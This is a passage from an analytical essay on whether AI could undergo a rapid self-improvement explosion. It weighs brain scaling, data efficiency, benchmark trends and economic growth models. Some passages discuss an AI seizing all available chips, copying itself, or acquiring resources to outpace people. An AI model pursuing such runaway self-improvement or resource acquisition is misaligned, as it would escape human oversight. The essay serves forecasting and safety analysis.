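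Evolution did once produce a better exponent, for how brain mass grows with the number of neurons. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy, because the neurons get larger. In primates, the same increase makes the brain only about 11 times as heavy. This makes large brains much easier to build, as a better manufacturing process does for chips, but these figures don't measure how much a brain learns with each neuron.

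Cell counts are also limited as evidence that brains and neural networks share a scaling curve, because they leave out the brain's wiring and learning rule. An LSTM and a transformer can have the same number of parameters but different scaling exponents.

### What tripling the brain achieved

Humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, and a chimpanzee's brain is less than a third the size of ours. Humans have language, science and cities, which chimpanzees lack, yet if brains followed the corrected Chinchilla formula, tripling the number of parameters would remove only 32 percent of the extra loss from having a finite network.

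One explanation is that ability rises steeply with brain size around the human level. If so, a modest increase in an AI's effective compute might also produce a large jump in ability. Another is that humans became just clever enough to pass on what they learned. Each generation could then start from the knowledge of the last, so the gap between the species grew for thousands of years while brains stayed about the same size.

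The second explanation fits better with how individual apes behave. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* observes that chimpanzees often seem to rival some humans in ingenuity, and people lived without farming or writing for most of our species' history. If culture made most of the difference, AI has already gained much of the benefit by training on human writing. But AI systems can also share knowledge by copying files, which is faster and more exact than teaching, so they might gain more in the same way.

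We can't separate these explanations with a single case. Humans also have longer childhoods than chimpanzees, and different vocal tracts and social lives. The comparison shows that tripling the brain, along with those other changes, can be enough to get from ape to human, but it doesn't show what another tripling would do.

### Why people differ more than their brains do

Beren Millidge pointed out a related puzzle in *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022). A small minority of people make most scientific advances, while some people struggle with simple reasoning. Yet brain size varies by less than a factor of two among healthy people, and under the Chinchilla formula even a doubling would remove only about 22 percent of the extra loss from finite size. If brains followed that formula, people should be nearly equal in intellectual ability.

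Measurements confirm that brain size explains only a little of this. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022), the largest analysis, combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 people and found a positive correlation between brain volume and IQ. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (2019) cites earlier estimates of 0.24 and 0.31 for this correlation, rising to 0.39 in studies with better intelligence tests. Brain volume has a standard deviation of roughly 10 percent, so these correlations imply that a person with a brain 10 percent larger than average scores 4 to 6 IQ points higher. Size accounts for 6 to 15 percent of the variation in scores.

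*The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) found that brain size and intelligence are linked within families too, so a better upbringing is unlikely to explain the whole link.

Volume may also be a poor measure of the number of neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) describes three studies in which the person with the most cortical neurons had at least about twice as many as the person with the fewest. Some of that spread could be measurement error. As *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* notes, nobody seems to have checked whether people with more neurons have higher IQs, perhaps because the counting method requires dissolving the brain.

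Millidge considered four explanations for the puzzle:

- A slightly lower loss might make many more tasks possible near the human level.
- The differences might be small on any objective scale and look large only because we compare people with one another.
- Harmful mutations might add noise to the brain's signals, so that everyone falls short of what a brain of that size could do.
- Some people's brains might have wiring that scales better.

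He favoured a mixture of the first and third, with a little of the second. He doubted the fourth because IQ seems to depend on the sum of many small genetic effects, whereas he would expect different architectures to produce distinct groups.

If he is right about mutations, large gains are possible without more neurons, more experience or a new basic design. That would make it more plausible that an AI could improve itself a lot by removing its own flaws. But no one has shown that mutations work this way, and neural networks have no obvious equivalent of mutations.

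### Cannell's case that brains are near the limit

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on neuroscience and deep learning, makes the most detailed argument that brains and neural networks lie on one curve. In his model, the ability of a well-designed learner depends on the total compute it uses to learn. For a brain, that is operations per second multiplied by learning time. He estimates about 10^17 operations for a honey bee, 2 × 10^21 for a cat, 2 × 10^22 for a raven and 10^25 for a human. The figure for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is 3 × 10^23, between the raven and the human.

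The order looks sensible, but it is weak evidence about how ability scales with compute. The bee, cat, raven and human would rank the same way if ability grew in proportion to compute, its logarithm or its twentieth root. Cannell's list also includes the computers that once secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which performed 5 × 10^28 operations without learning anything. So compute predicts ability only among good learners, and we still need to know how good a learner can be.

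Cannell also argues that brains are close to the physical limits on efficiency. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he responds to Yudkowsky's claim that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the laws of thermodynamics require. Cannell estimates that the brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, or 10^−13 joules per operation. A millionfold improvement would leave about one electronvolt per operation, which he thinks is too little for any practical machine to compute reliably.

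Even if this is correct, it limits how little energy each operation can use, not how few operations learning can take. A computer with perfect chips can still run a slow algorithm. Data centres also use millions of times more power than a brain, so an AI could surpass the brain without being more energy-efficient. Brains themselves vary in efficiency. Bird neurons use a third as much glucose as mammal neurons, and ravens do very well with very small brains.

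Cannell argues from history that a better learning algorithm is unlikely to bring a sudden gain of many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution repeatedly produced similar solutions in distant lineages, and engineers later arrived at neural networks too. This convergence is evidence for his view, but evolution could only produce designs that grow from cells and run on food. It never produced a learner that can copy its memories or send an exact error signal to every connection.

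He then uses the brain to estimate how long a round of self-improvement would take. He estimates that training a human-level AI takes 10^24 to 10^26 operations, and he assumes that each further level takes ten times more. Even an AI that controlled all of the roughly one million high-end AI chips he counted could perform only about 10^26 operations a day, so at the top of his range, the first step above human level would take about ten days. The world now has many more chips, so this limit has weakened. The estimate also assumes that the AI must retrain from scratch each time.

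### How much more do language models use?

One argument that better learning methods exist is that people encounter far fewer words than language models train on. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimates that a child encounters up to 100 million words by about age 13. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates 200 million tokens by adulthood, assuming about 2,000 words an hour. Recent open models have trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, and Patel thinks the largest models may have used more than 100 trillion.

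The compute gap is much smaller. By Cannell's figures, a brain performs 10^23 operations over 32 years, or up to 10^26 if we count what a GPU would need to do the same work. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of 6 × N × D, its training took almost 4 × 10^25 operations. A model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's guess for today's frontier, would need about 10^27 operations to train on 40 trillion tokens, or fewer if it used only some of its parameters for each token.

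| Resource | Human | Language model | The model uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words or tokens | 100 to 200 million | 15 to 100 trillion | 75,000 to 1 million times as much |
| Training compute | 10^23 to 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 to 10^27 | 0.4 to 10,000 times as much |

So the gap is five or six orders of magnitude for words, but between zero and four for compute. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts the gap in words at three or four, which was more accurate when training sets were smaller.

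The table's ratios compare only what each learner used. A language model also learns far more facts and languages than any person, and it might reach a child's level with much less text than it was trained on. On tasks that both can do, the gap in learning efficiency is therefore smaller than the table suggests, but nobody knows by how much.

Network size is one possible reason for the difference. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and larger networks learn more from each example. Patel calculated how much this could help if a network were infinitely large. Such a network would have no extra loss from finite size, so it could train on less data and still match the total loss of a model whose compute budget is balanced between parameters and data. It would need less data by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β), where α and β are the exponents for parameters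 and data. This factor is 8.5 with the original Chinchilla formula and 7 with the corrected one.

A factor of 7 or 8.5 is tiny compared with 75,000, and Patel concludes that humans are on "a different scaling curve altogether". But this calculation applies the formula at a ratio of parameters to data far from that of any language model trained so far. Chinchilla had one parameter for every 20 tokens, while an adult brain has about 500,000 synapses for every word it has heard.

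### Training on a child's share of words

BabyLM tests the difference directly. Its main track allows 100 million words of training text, and a smaller track allows 10 million. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a grammar test, which checks whether a model gives the correct sentence in a pair a higher probability. All of them fell short of humans on broader tests of understanding. The previous year's winning design, retrained as a baseline, still had the best overall score in the main track, 43.5 against 39.0 for the best new model.

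The latest results are similar. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that its model had the best main-track score for basic world knowledge on the 2026 leaderboard, 59.54. Guessing would score about 50. The model ranked sixth or seventh of 55 entries overall.

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed this work in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* and found that models trained on realistic amounts and kinds of speech generally don't match human performance on syntax. Making the data more childlike had mixed effects, and arranging it from simple to complex didn't reliably help. Some winning models hardly used childlike data. One trained partly on educational web pages and machine-written textbooks, and only about 10 percent of its text was speech to children. Most models also read their text several times, whereas a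 child hears each sentence once.

BabyLM shows that today's small models learn less than children from the same number of words. But the contest doesn't match their compute. The main baseline has about 120 million parameters and reads its 100 million words ten times, which takes roughly 10^18 operations. Even on Cannell's lowest figure, a child's brain performs tens of thousands of times more by age 12. A vastly larger network might close some of the gap, although the 2025 entries in the main track showed no strong link between compute and score. In the best experiments with fixed data, more compute has cut the text needed by only about a factor of five.

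### Does other experience fill the gap?

The genome is too small to contain a trained network, so evolution could not have given children the kind of head start that pretraining gives a chatbot. The genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Recording only whether each of 100 trillion synapses is on or off would take more than 16,000 times as many bits. Patel concludes that evolution found a good way to learn, including what to treat as an error or a reward, and that the learning happens within a lifetime.

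Solomonoff's guarantee implies that a learner that averaged over every possible genome would incur at most 6 billion bits of extra loss from not knowing the right one, or about 0.0004 bits per token over 15 trillion tokens. So a learner wouldn't need to read trillions of tokens just because it lacked this inherited information. Finding the right genome could still take an enormous amount of compute. Brains are therefore still evidence for a better method even though they evolved, but their evolution suggests that the method fits in 750 megabytes and may be very hard to find.

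Prior knowledge also makes some comparisons between people and AI unfair. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on LessWrong, describes an experiment in which people finished a simple video game in under two minutes. When researchers disguised the objects so that players couldn't recognise ladders or enemies, players took over 20 minutes. Most of the same changes barely slowed a learning algorithm, which had started without that knowledge. Similarly, a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours already has 16 years of experience of the physical world.

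A child also sees, hears and touches things. The LessWrong essay estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2.4 × 10^15 bits by age 12, roughly 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. By this count, children get more data than language models. But most of what we see is highly predictable, and Patel puts all of a person's sensory experience by adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. By that estimate, language models would still get about 30 to 10,000 times as much data as a person.

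People who are blind from birth are the best test of whether the eyes supply most of the useful data. If they did, these people should be far less capable, and they aren't. Steven Byrnes, who expects brain-like AI to need very little compute, makes this point in the essay's comments and extends it to people who are both deaf and blind. So general intelligence doesn't depend on the huge volume of visual data, though vision may help a child learn what words mean.

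Children act as well as watch, and they can ask about whatever confuses them. So far, BabyLM has found no large benefit from imitating these ways of learning. In 2025, the best model that could learn from a teacher model's feedback scored 37.6 overall, while the best text-only baseline scored 43.5. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no interactive entry had outperformed the models in the main track, and that no entry trained on both images and text had beaten the baselines. There were few entries of either kind, and a teacher model's feedback is a poor substitute for years of handling objects and talking to adults.

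Acting has helped more in video games. EfficientZero V2, a system from 2024, learns to predict what a game will do next and then plans with those predictions. After two hours of play, it beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games. But it did very badly on some games that require long exploration, scoring 100 on one where people score about 70,000. Part of the brain's advantage may therefore come from rehearsing events in imagination, which replaces experience with computation. The LessWrong essay argues that most ways of closing the data gap work like this. If so, copying the brain would help an AI that is short of data much more than one that is short of compute.

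### One point on an unknown curve

None of this evidence reveals the brain's scaling exponent. Suppose, for illustration, that a person learns as much from 200 million tokens as a language model does from 40 trillion, and that the model's extra loss from finite data is B × D^(−0.37), as in the corrected Chinchilla formula. The brain could have the same exponent and a B about 90 times smaller, or the same B and an exponent of 0.61, since both curves pass through the one point we have.

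With ten times as much data, the first learner's extra loss would fall by 57 percent and the second's by 75 percent. The brain could even have a worse exponent than a transformer and make up for it with a much smaller B. To find out which is true, someone would have to measure the same skill in people with a hundred times less experience and in people with a hundred times more, but nobody lives long enough to get that much experience.

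Loss is also a poor way to compare people with language models. Even GPT-2, a small network from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than humans do, so a graph of loss would make the brain look like the worse learner. The brain's advantage shows up only in what people can do with what they have learned.

Either curve would weaken the case against FOOM. A better exponent would contradict the premise that no method can beat today's exponent, and a constant factor of 200,000 in data would make it hard to argue that the remaining constant-factor gains are small. Both conclusions depend on how much of the data gap remains after adjusting for prior knowledge, sensory input and what each learner ends up knowing.

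The brain supports a weaker conclusion about compute. If it needs 10,000 times fewer operations than a frontier model, an AI that matched it could cut its reducible loss by about 80 percent on the corrected Chinchilla curve without new chips. But if the brain's operation count is near the top of Cannell's range, matching it would save no compute.

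## Does slowly falling loss mean slowly rising ability?

The case against FOOM is about loss, but FOOM is a rise in what AI can do. GPT-2 already seems to predict the next token better than people do, but it would be useless as a researcher. So even if loss can only fall slowly, the argument works only if small falls in loss bring only small gains in ability.

### Small errors and long tasks

Many useful tasks are long series of steps, and any step can go wrong. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is p^n, which equals one half when

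n = ln 2 / (−ln p)

Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 raises n from 69 steps to 693. A test of single steps would show an improvement of only 0.9 percentage points, but the model could finish tasks ten times as long.

When errors are rare, the task length n is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles n. If the error rate fell in proportion to reducible loss, n would still grow only as a power law in compute. On the corrected Chinchilla fit, ten times the compute would increase n by only about 50 percent, and a tenfold increase in n would take about 400,000 times the compute.

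In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how long models can work without an error when a task needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All the models except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Larger models lasted much longer, and the gains from size didn't seem to diminish, though the team tested too few sizes to fit a scaling law.

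The errors were not independent. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, models made more errors later on. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reason before they answer didn't have the problem.

Reasoning models could also do far more in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words each model could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, those lengths would imply per-step accuracies of 99.99 percent for GPT-5 and 99.81 percent for Gemini, so a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points would explain an 18-fold difference in length.

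Adding up numbers is much simpler than real work, and the formula can mislead in both directions. An AI that tests its own program and fixes the bugs can finish far more steps than the formula predicts from its error rate. But real tasks also contain steps of very different difficulty. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every step carried the same small risk, GPT-5 would have succeeded about half the time on nearly all of them. A model can't complete some tasks because it can't do one crucial step, and making fewer mistakes on the other steps wouldn't help.

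### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Researchers can't predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models, whose scores are no better than guessing. If important abilities arrive this way, a slightly lower loss could bring a large and unexpected gain.

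In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the jumps might come from the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that all-or-nothing scores can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right half the time scores 0.1 percent. At 80 percent per token it scores 11 percent, and at 95 percent it scores 60 percent, by the same arithmetic that applies to long tasks.

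Du, Zeng and colleagues objected in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that some of these smoother metrics reward things other than ability. The Brier score, for example, adds up the squared gaps between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that is always certain of option A averages about 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. The second model scores better, although neither uses the question to choose its answer.

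*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who concluded that emergent abilities appear when pretraining loss reaches a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains even with continuous metrics. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), likewise argues that performance on some tasks, including modular arithmetic, still jumps when the metric is changed.

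Who is right matters less for FOOM than one might expect. If Schaeffer's team is right, the jumps are easier to predict but can still be important. A program with 95 percent of its lines correct may not run at all, so for many purposes we care about the all-or-nothing score.

Opponents of FOOM have a better reply based on average performance across many tasks. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues found in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) that they could predict a model's average error, though predictions for single tasks were much noisier. Sudden gains on different tasks come at different times, so the average improves steadily, as in the theory that networks learn knowledge in separate pieces. For a tipping point to cause FOOM, many abilities would have to arrive together, or one would have to matter far more than the others. The ability to do AI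 research is the obvious candidate for that one, but nobody knows whether it has a tipping point or at what loss it would occur.

### Predicting test scores from loss

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked how often loss predicts performance on particular tests. It looked for a simple, regular relation between loss and score on the 46 tasks that Gadre's team had used, and found one for 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores jumped, changed direction, varied erratically, showed no trend or fell as models improved.

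Small changes in method could change or even reverse the results. On a test of conversational question answering, models trained on the RedPajama text collection seemed to improve faster than models trained on another collection, C4, when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to improve faster. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell irregularly in one team's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's. Among other differences, the two teams had offered different numbers of answer choices.

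So loss is an unreliable guide to any single ability. But the irregular tasks include some on which better models did worse, so the 39 percent figure doesn't show that ability rises faster than loss falls. Some of the irregularity also comes from weak experiments. One test showed no trend among models with similar losses, but a trend appeared among models with a wider range of losses.

Later work found a more dependable link between loss and ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who showed that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss have matching capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or how they split text into tokens. This helps the case against FOOM, because a new architecture that barely lowers the loss would barely improve the model's abilities. But an AI researcher can also change the data or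 add reinforcement learning, and the result doesn't cover those changes.

Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published a history of its models' perplexity, the exponential of pretraining loss, and proposed using it as a measure for pacing AI progress.

### How fast is ability rising?

METR measures ability by the length of the tasks an AI can complete. It pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to an AI's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The AI's 50 percent time horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the AI usually finishes them much faster.

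*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 197 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023.

The horizon has grown much faster than pretraining loss alone would suggest. In the simple model of long tasks, doubling the horizon means halving the error rate. If the error rate followed the reducible loss, each halving would take about 50 times the effective compute, so a doubling every 131 days would require effective compute to grow more than 50,000-fold a year. Even if better algorithms contributed a factor of 50, the top of Anson Ho's range, physical compute would have had to grow about 1,000-fold a year, far faster than it did. Reinforcement learning,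 longer reasoning, better data and tools can all lengthen the tasks a model completes without a matching fall in pretraining loss.

The horizons are uncertain, but their growth rate is more secure. METR's 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because its tests contained too few tasks that the model couldn't do. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, though a plausible systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

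In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

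Results from inside AI companies are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The gap is partly because METR times people who are new to a task, and an insider may be up to ten times faster.

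Naam also argues that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. If this continues, benchmark horizons exaggerate the growth in useful ability as well as its level. But the data cover only a few months at one company, and researchers may give AI harder tasks as it improves.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a wider range of benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Extending its trend line to 12 November 2026 gives a record score of 168, with a 90 percent range of 164 to 174.

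Some other measures have sped up too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress. The ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests all sped up, and trends for reasoning models were roughly two to three times as steep. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems that models had only five attempts and no external tools to solve, showed no acceleration. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

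Anthropic's own version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to a METR investigation described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

High scores still don't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

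### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

The ECI has risen in a straight line since late 2024 while time horizons have grown exponentially, but both trends largely describe the same progress. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles about every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's recent figure.

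Toby Ord has made the general point that whether progress is "linear" or "exponential" depends on the scale. Chess ratings are a good example. In the Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings determines the expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

Suppose a chess program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 200 points a year:

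| Year | Rating lead | Expected score | Ratio of points won to points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 200 | 76% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 400 | 91% | 10 |
| 3 | 600 | 97% | 32 |
| 4 | 800 | 99% | 100 |

The rating rises linearly, the ratio of points rises exponentially, and the expected score almost stops rising, though all three describe the same games. Someone could therefore choose the expected score (third column) to show that progress was slowing, or the ratio of points (fourth column) to show an explosion.

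The same choice affects claims about diminishing returns. Each doubling of compute adds a roughly constant number of rating points to a chess program. Its rating therefore grows only as the logarithm of compute, but its ratio of points won to points lost grows as a power of compute.

To judge whether FOOM is possible, we need a measure tied to the feedback loop, such as how much an AI with a given score speeds up AI research. Neither the ECI nor the time horizon measures this directly. Until we know how each converts into research speed, we can't treat a straight line on the ECI as evidence against FOOM or exponential growth in time horizons as evidence for it.

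### When a small advantage decides a contest

Even a gain that is small on every reasonable scale can have large effects. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, against people who think the difficulty of hard problems will keep AI weak. One of them, Naam, considered in an earlier essay what would happen if the difficulty of designing a mind grew as the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as the team, or about 70 percent as intelligent as the AI itself. Gwern replies that an AI could always match its own level by copying itself, and that Naam's calculation holds computing resources fixed when an AI could obtain more.

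Gwern also disputes the assumption that hard problems leave little room for improvement. Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern finding perfect solutions in the worst case, and a good approximation often takes much less computation. Finding the shortest route through many cities is hard, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible.

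Gwern's main example of a small advantage with a large effect is chess. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2,882, and the best program in 2016 had a rating of about 3,358. The difference gives the program an expected score of 0.94 per game. If we treat this as its chance of winning each game, it wins a five-game match 99.8 percent of the time. The advantage in any single move is even smaller, but it accumulates over the game and then over the match. Gwern argues that small advantages accumulate similarly in careers, companies and investments. An investor who does 1 percent better every year can eventually become far richer than other investors.

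The best reply is that chess suits this argument unusually well. Both players start with equal pieces, know all the rules, and only need to think. Even in chess, resources can outweigh skill, since no player can win with a lone king against a king and queen. Outside chess, an AI may lack money, equipment or information, and luck often matters more than a slight difference in judgment.

AI research also isn't mainly a contest against an opponent. A program can beat Carlsen by being slightly better than he is, but being slightly better than every human researcher doesn't make the next halving of loss easier. Gwern's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that AI will have little effect than against the claim that it will improve slowly. Gwern considers it enough for AI to end up above human intelligence, even without endless acceleration.

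Small advantages could still help one project pull away from the others, which a local FOOM requires. A company whose AI is slightly better than its rivals' might win most of the customers and spend the revenue on more chips. But chip factories and power stations take years to build, so a FOOM that began this way would start slowly.

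## Can self-improvement run away despite diminishing returns?

The third premise of the case against FOOM is that the remaining constant-factor gains are too small or too slow to cause runaway progress. The fourth is that compute and data grow slowly because they are physical. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, which is fast but amounts to only about 35 percent in three months. Hardware is therefore nearly fixed over the length of a FOOM, and the question is whether better software alone could make progress run away.

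### From neutrons to research

In a nuclear reactor, Yudkowsky's factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. In the first self-sustaining reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because k would have been below 1 without the roughly 0.6 percent of neutrons that were released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. So k determines whether a chain reaction grows, but its speed also depends on how long each neutron takes to produce new ones.

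For AI, k is how much further improvement one unit of improvement causes. In *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, Millidge inferred from the scaling laws that k was below 1. But a loss exponent only measures how much the loss falls when effective compute rises. To calculate k, we also need to know how much a lower loss speeds up research and how much that research raises effective compute.

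Even with the same loss exponent, the answer can change completely depending on how much a lower loss speeds up research. On the corrected Chinchilla fit, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the effective compute. If that halving makes the AI only twice as fast at research, research speed grows slowly, as effective compute to the power 0.18. If it makes the AI 50 times as fast, research speed grows in proportion to effective compute. If it makes the AI 1,000 times as fast, the power is about 1.8.

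An AI can also benefit from better software even if its loss stays the same. If a lab halves the compute needed to run a model, it can run twice as many copies on the same chips, and all of them can do research.

### A growth model for AI research

Economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into better technology, which Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

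A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is positive if ideas get harder to find as technology improves. With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, A grows more slowly than exponentially.

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent work applies this to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI can do research as well as people. The amount of research labour is then the compute C multiplied by the efficiency with which the software uses it, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

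dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this has the form dA/dt = cA^r, where the returns parameter r is 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than any exponential when r is above 1, or equivalently when λ is greater than β. This means the extra labour from each gain must more than offset the greater difficulty of finding the next one.

The loss exponent doesn't appear in this condition. Progress could accelerate on the same chips even if every improvement were a constant factor and each were harder to find than the last. Human population growth may have followed a similar pattern. Ord cites Michael Kremer's finding that the population's growth rate rose roughly in proportion to its size over the last million years. This fits a loop where better technology supports more people, and more people have more ideas.

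The model strictly describes an explosion of labour, since the AI workers become more numerous but not more intelligent. Ord regards it as a rough lower bound, because AI could also work on its own intelligence whenever that was a better use of effort.

Here, r always means the power, but Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use r for the ratio λ/β. Both have a threshold at 1, because both exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but elsewhere they differ. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the power is 1.3 and the ratio is 2.

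The ratio λ/β is easier to estimate from history. When efficiency (A) grows at a steady rate, L^λ × A^(−β) must stay constant, so λ times the growth rate of research labour (L) equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. The ratio is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour.

### How long would ten doublings take?

Nobody knows how much more efficient today's methods could become, but suppose there is room for a 1,000-fold gain, or about ten doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes six months, Eth and Davidson's estimate of the recent pace. In the growth equation, going from A to 2A takes time proportional to A^(1−r), so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

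| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 21 months | 121 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 2 | 0.5 | 9 hours | 12 months |

An r above 1 isn't enough for FOOM. At r = 1.2, progress accelerates throughout but still takes almost three years. Only the last row looks like FOOM, because its final five doublings take 11 days in total.

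The starting speed matters as much as r, because every total in the table is proportional to the length of the first doubling. Eth and Davidson argue that soon after AI can do all of AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. If research labour rose 1,000-fold and λ were 0.5, research would go about 32 times as fast, and the first doubling would take about six days. All ten doublings would then take under four months at r = 0.8 and just over one month at r = 1.2.

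So an r below 1 doesn't rule out FOOM either. Efficiency could still rise 1,000-fold within four months, even if each doubling took longer than the last. To rule this out, a defender of the third premise would have to show that efficiency has much less room to improve, or that so many extra researchers would add little.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Better hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, higher spending 2.5 and better algorithms 3. At that rate, a 1,000-fold gain is worth three years of recent progress. Making that much progress in four months would be a shock, but it might not take AI from human level to vastly superhuman.

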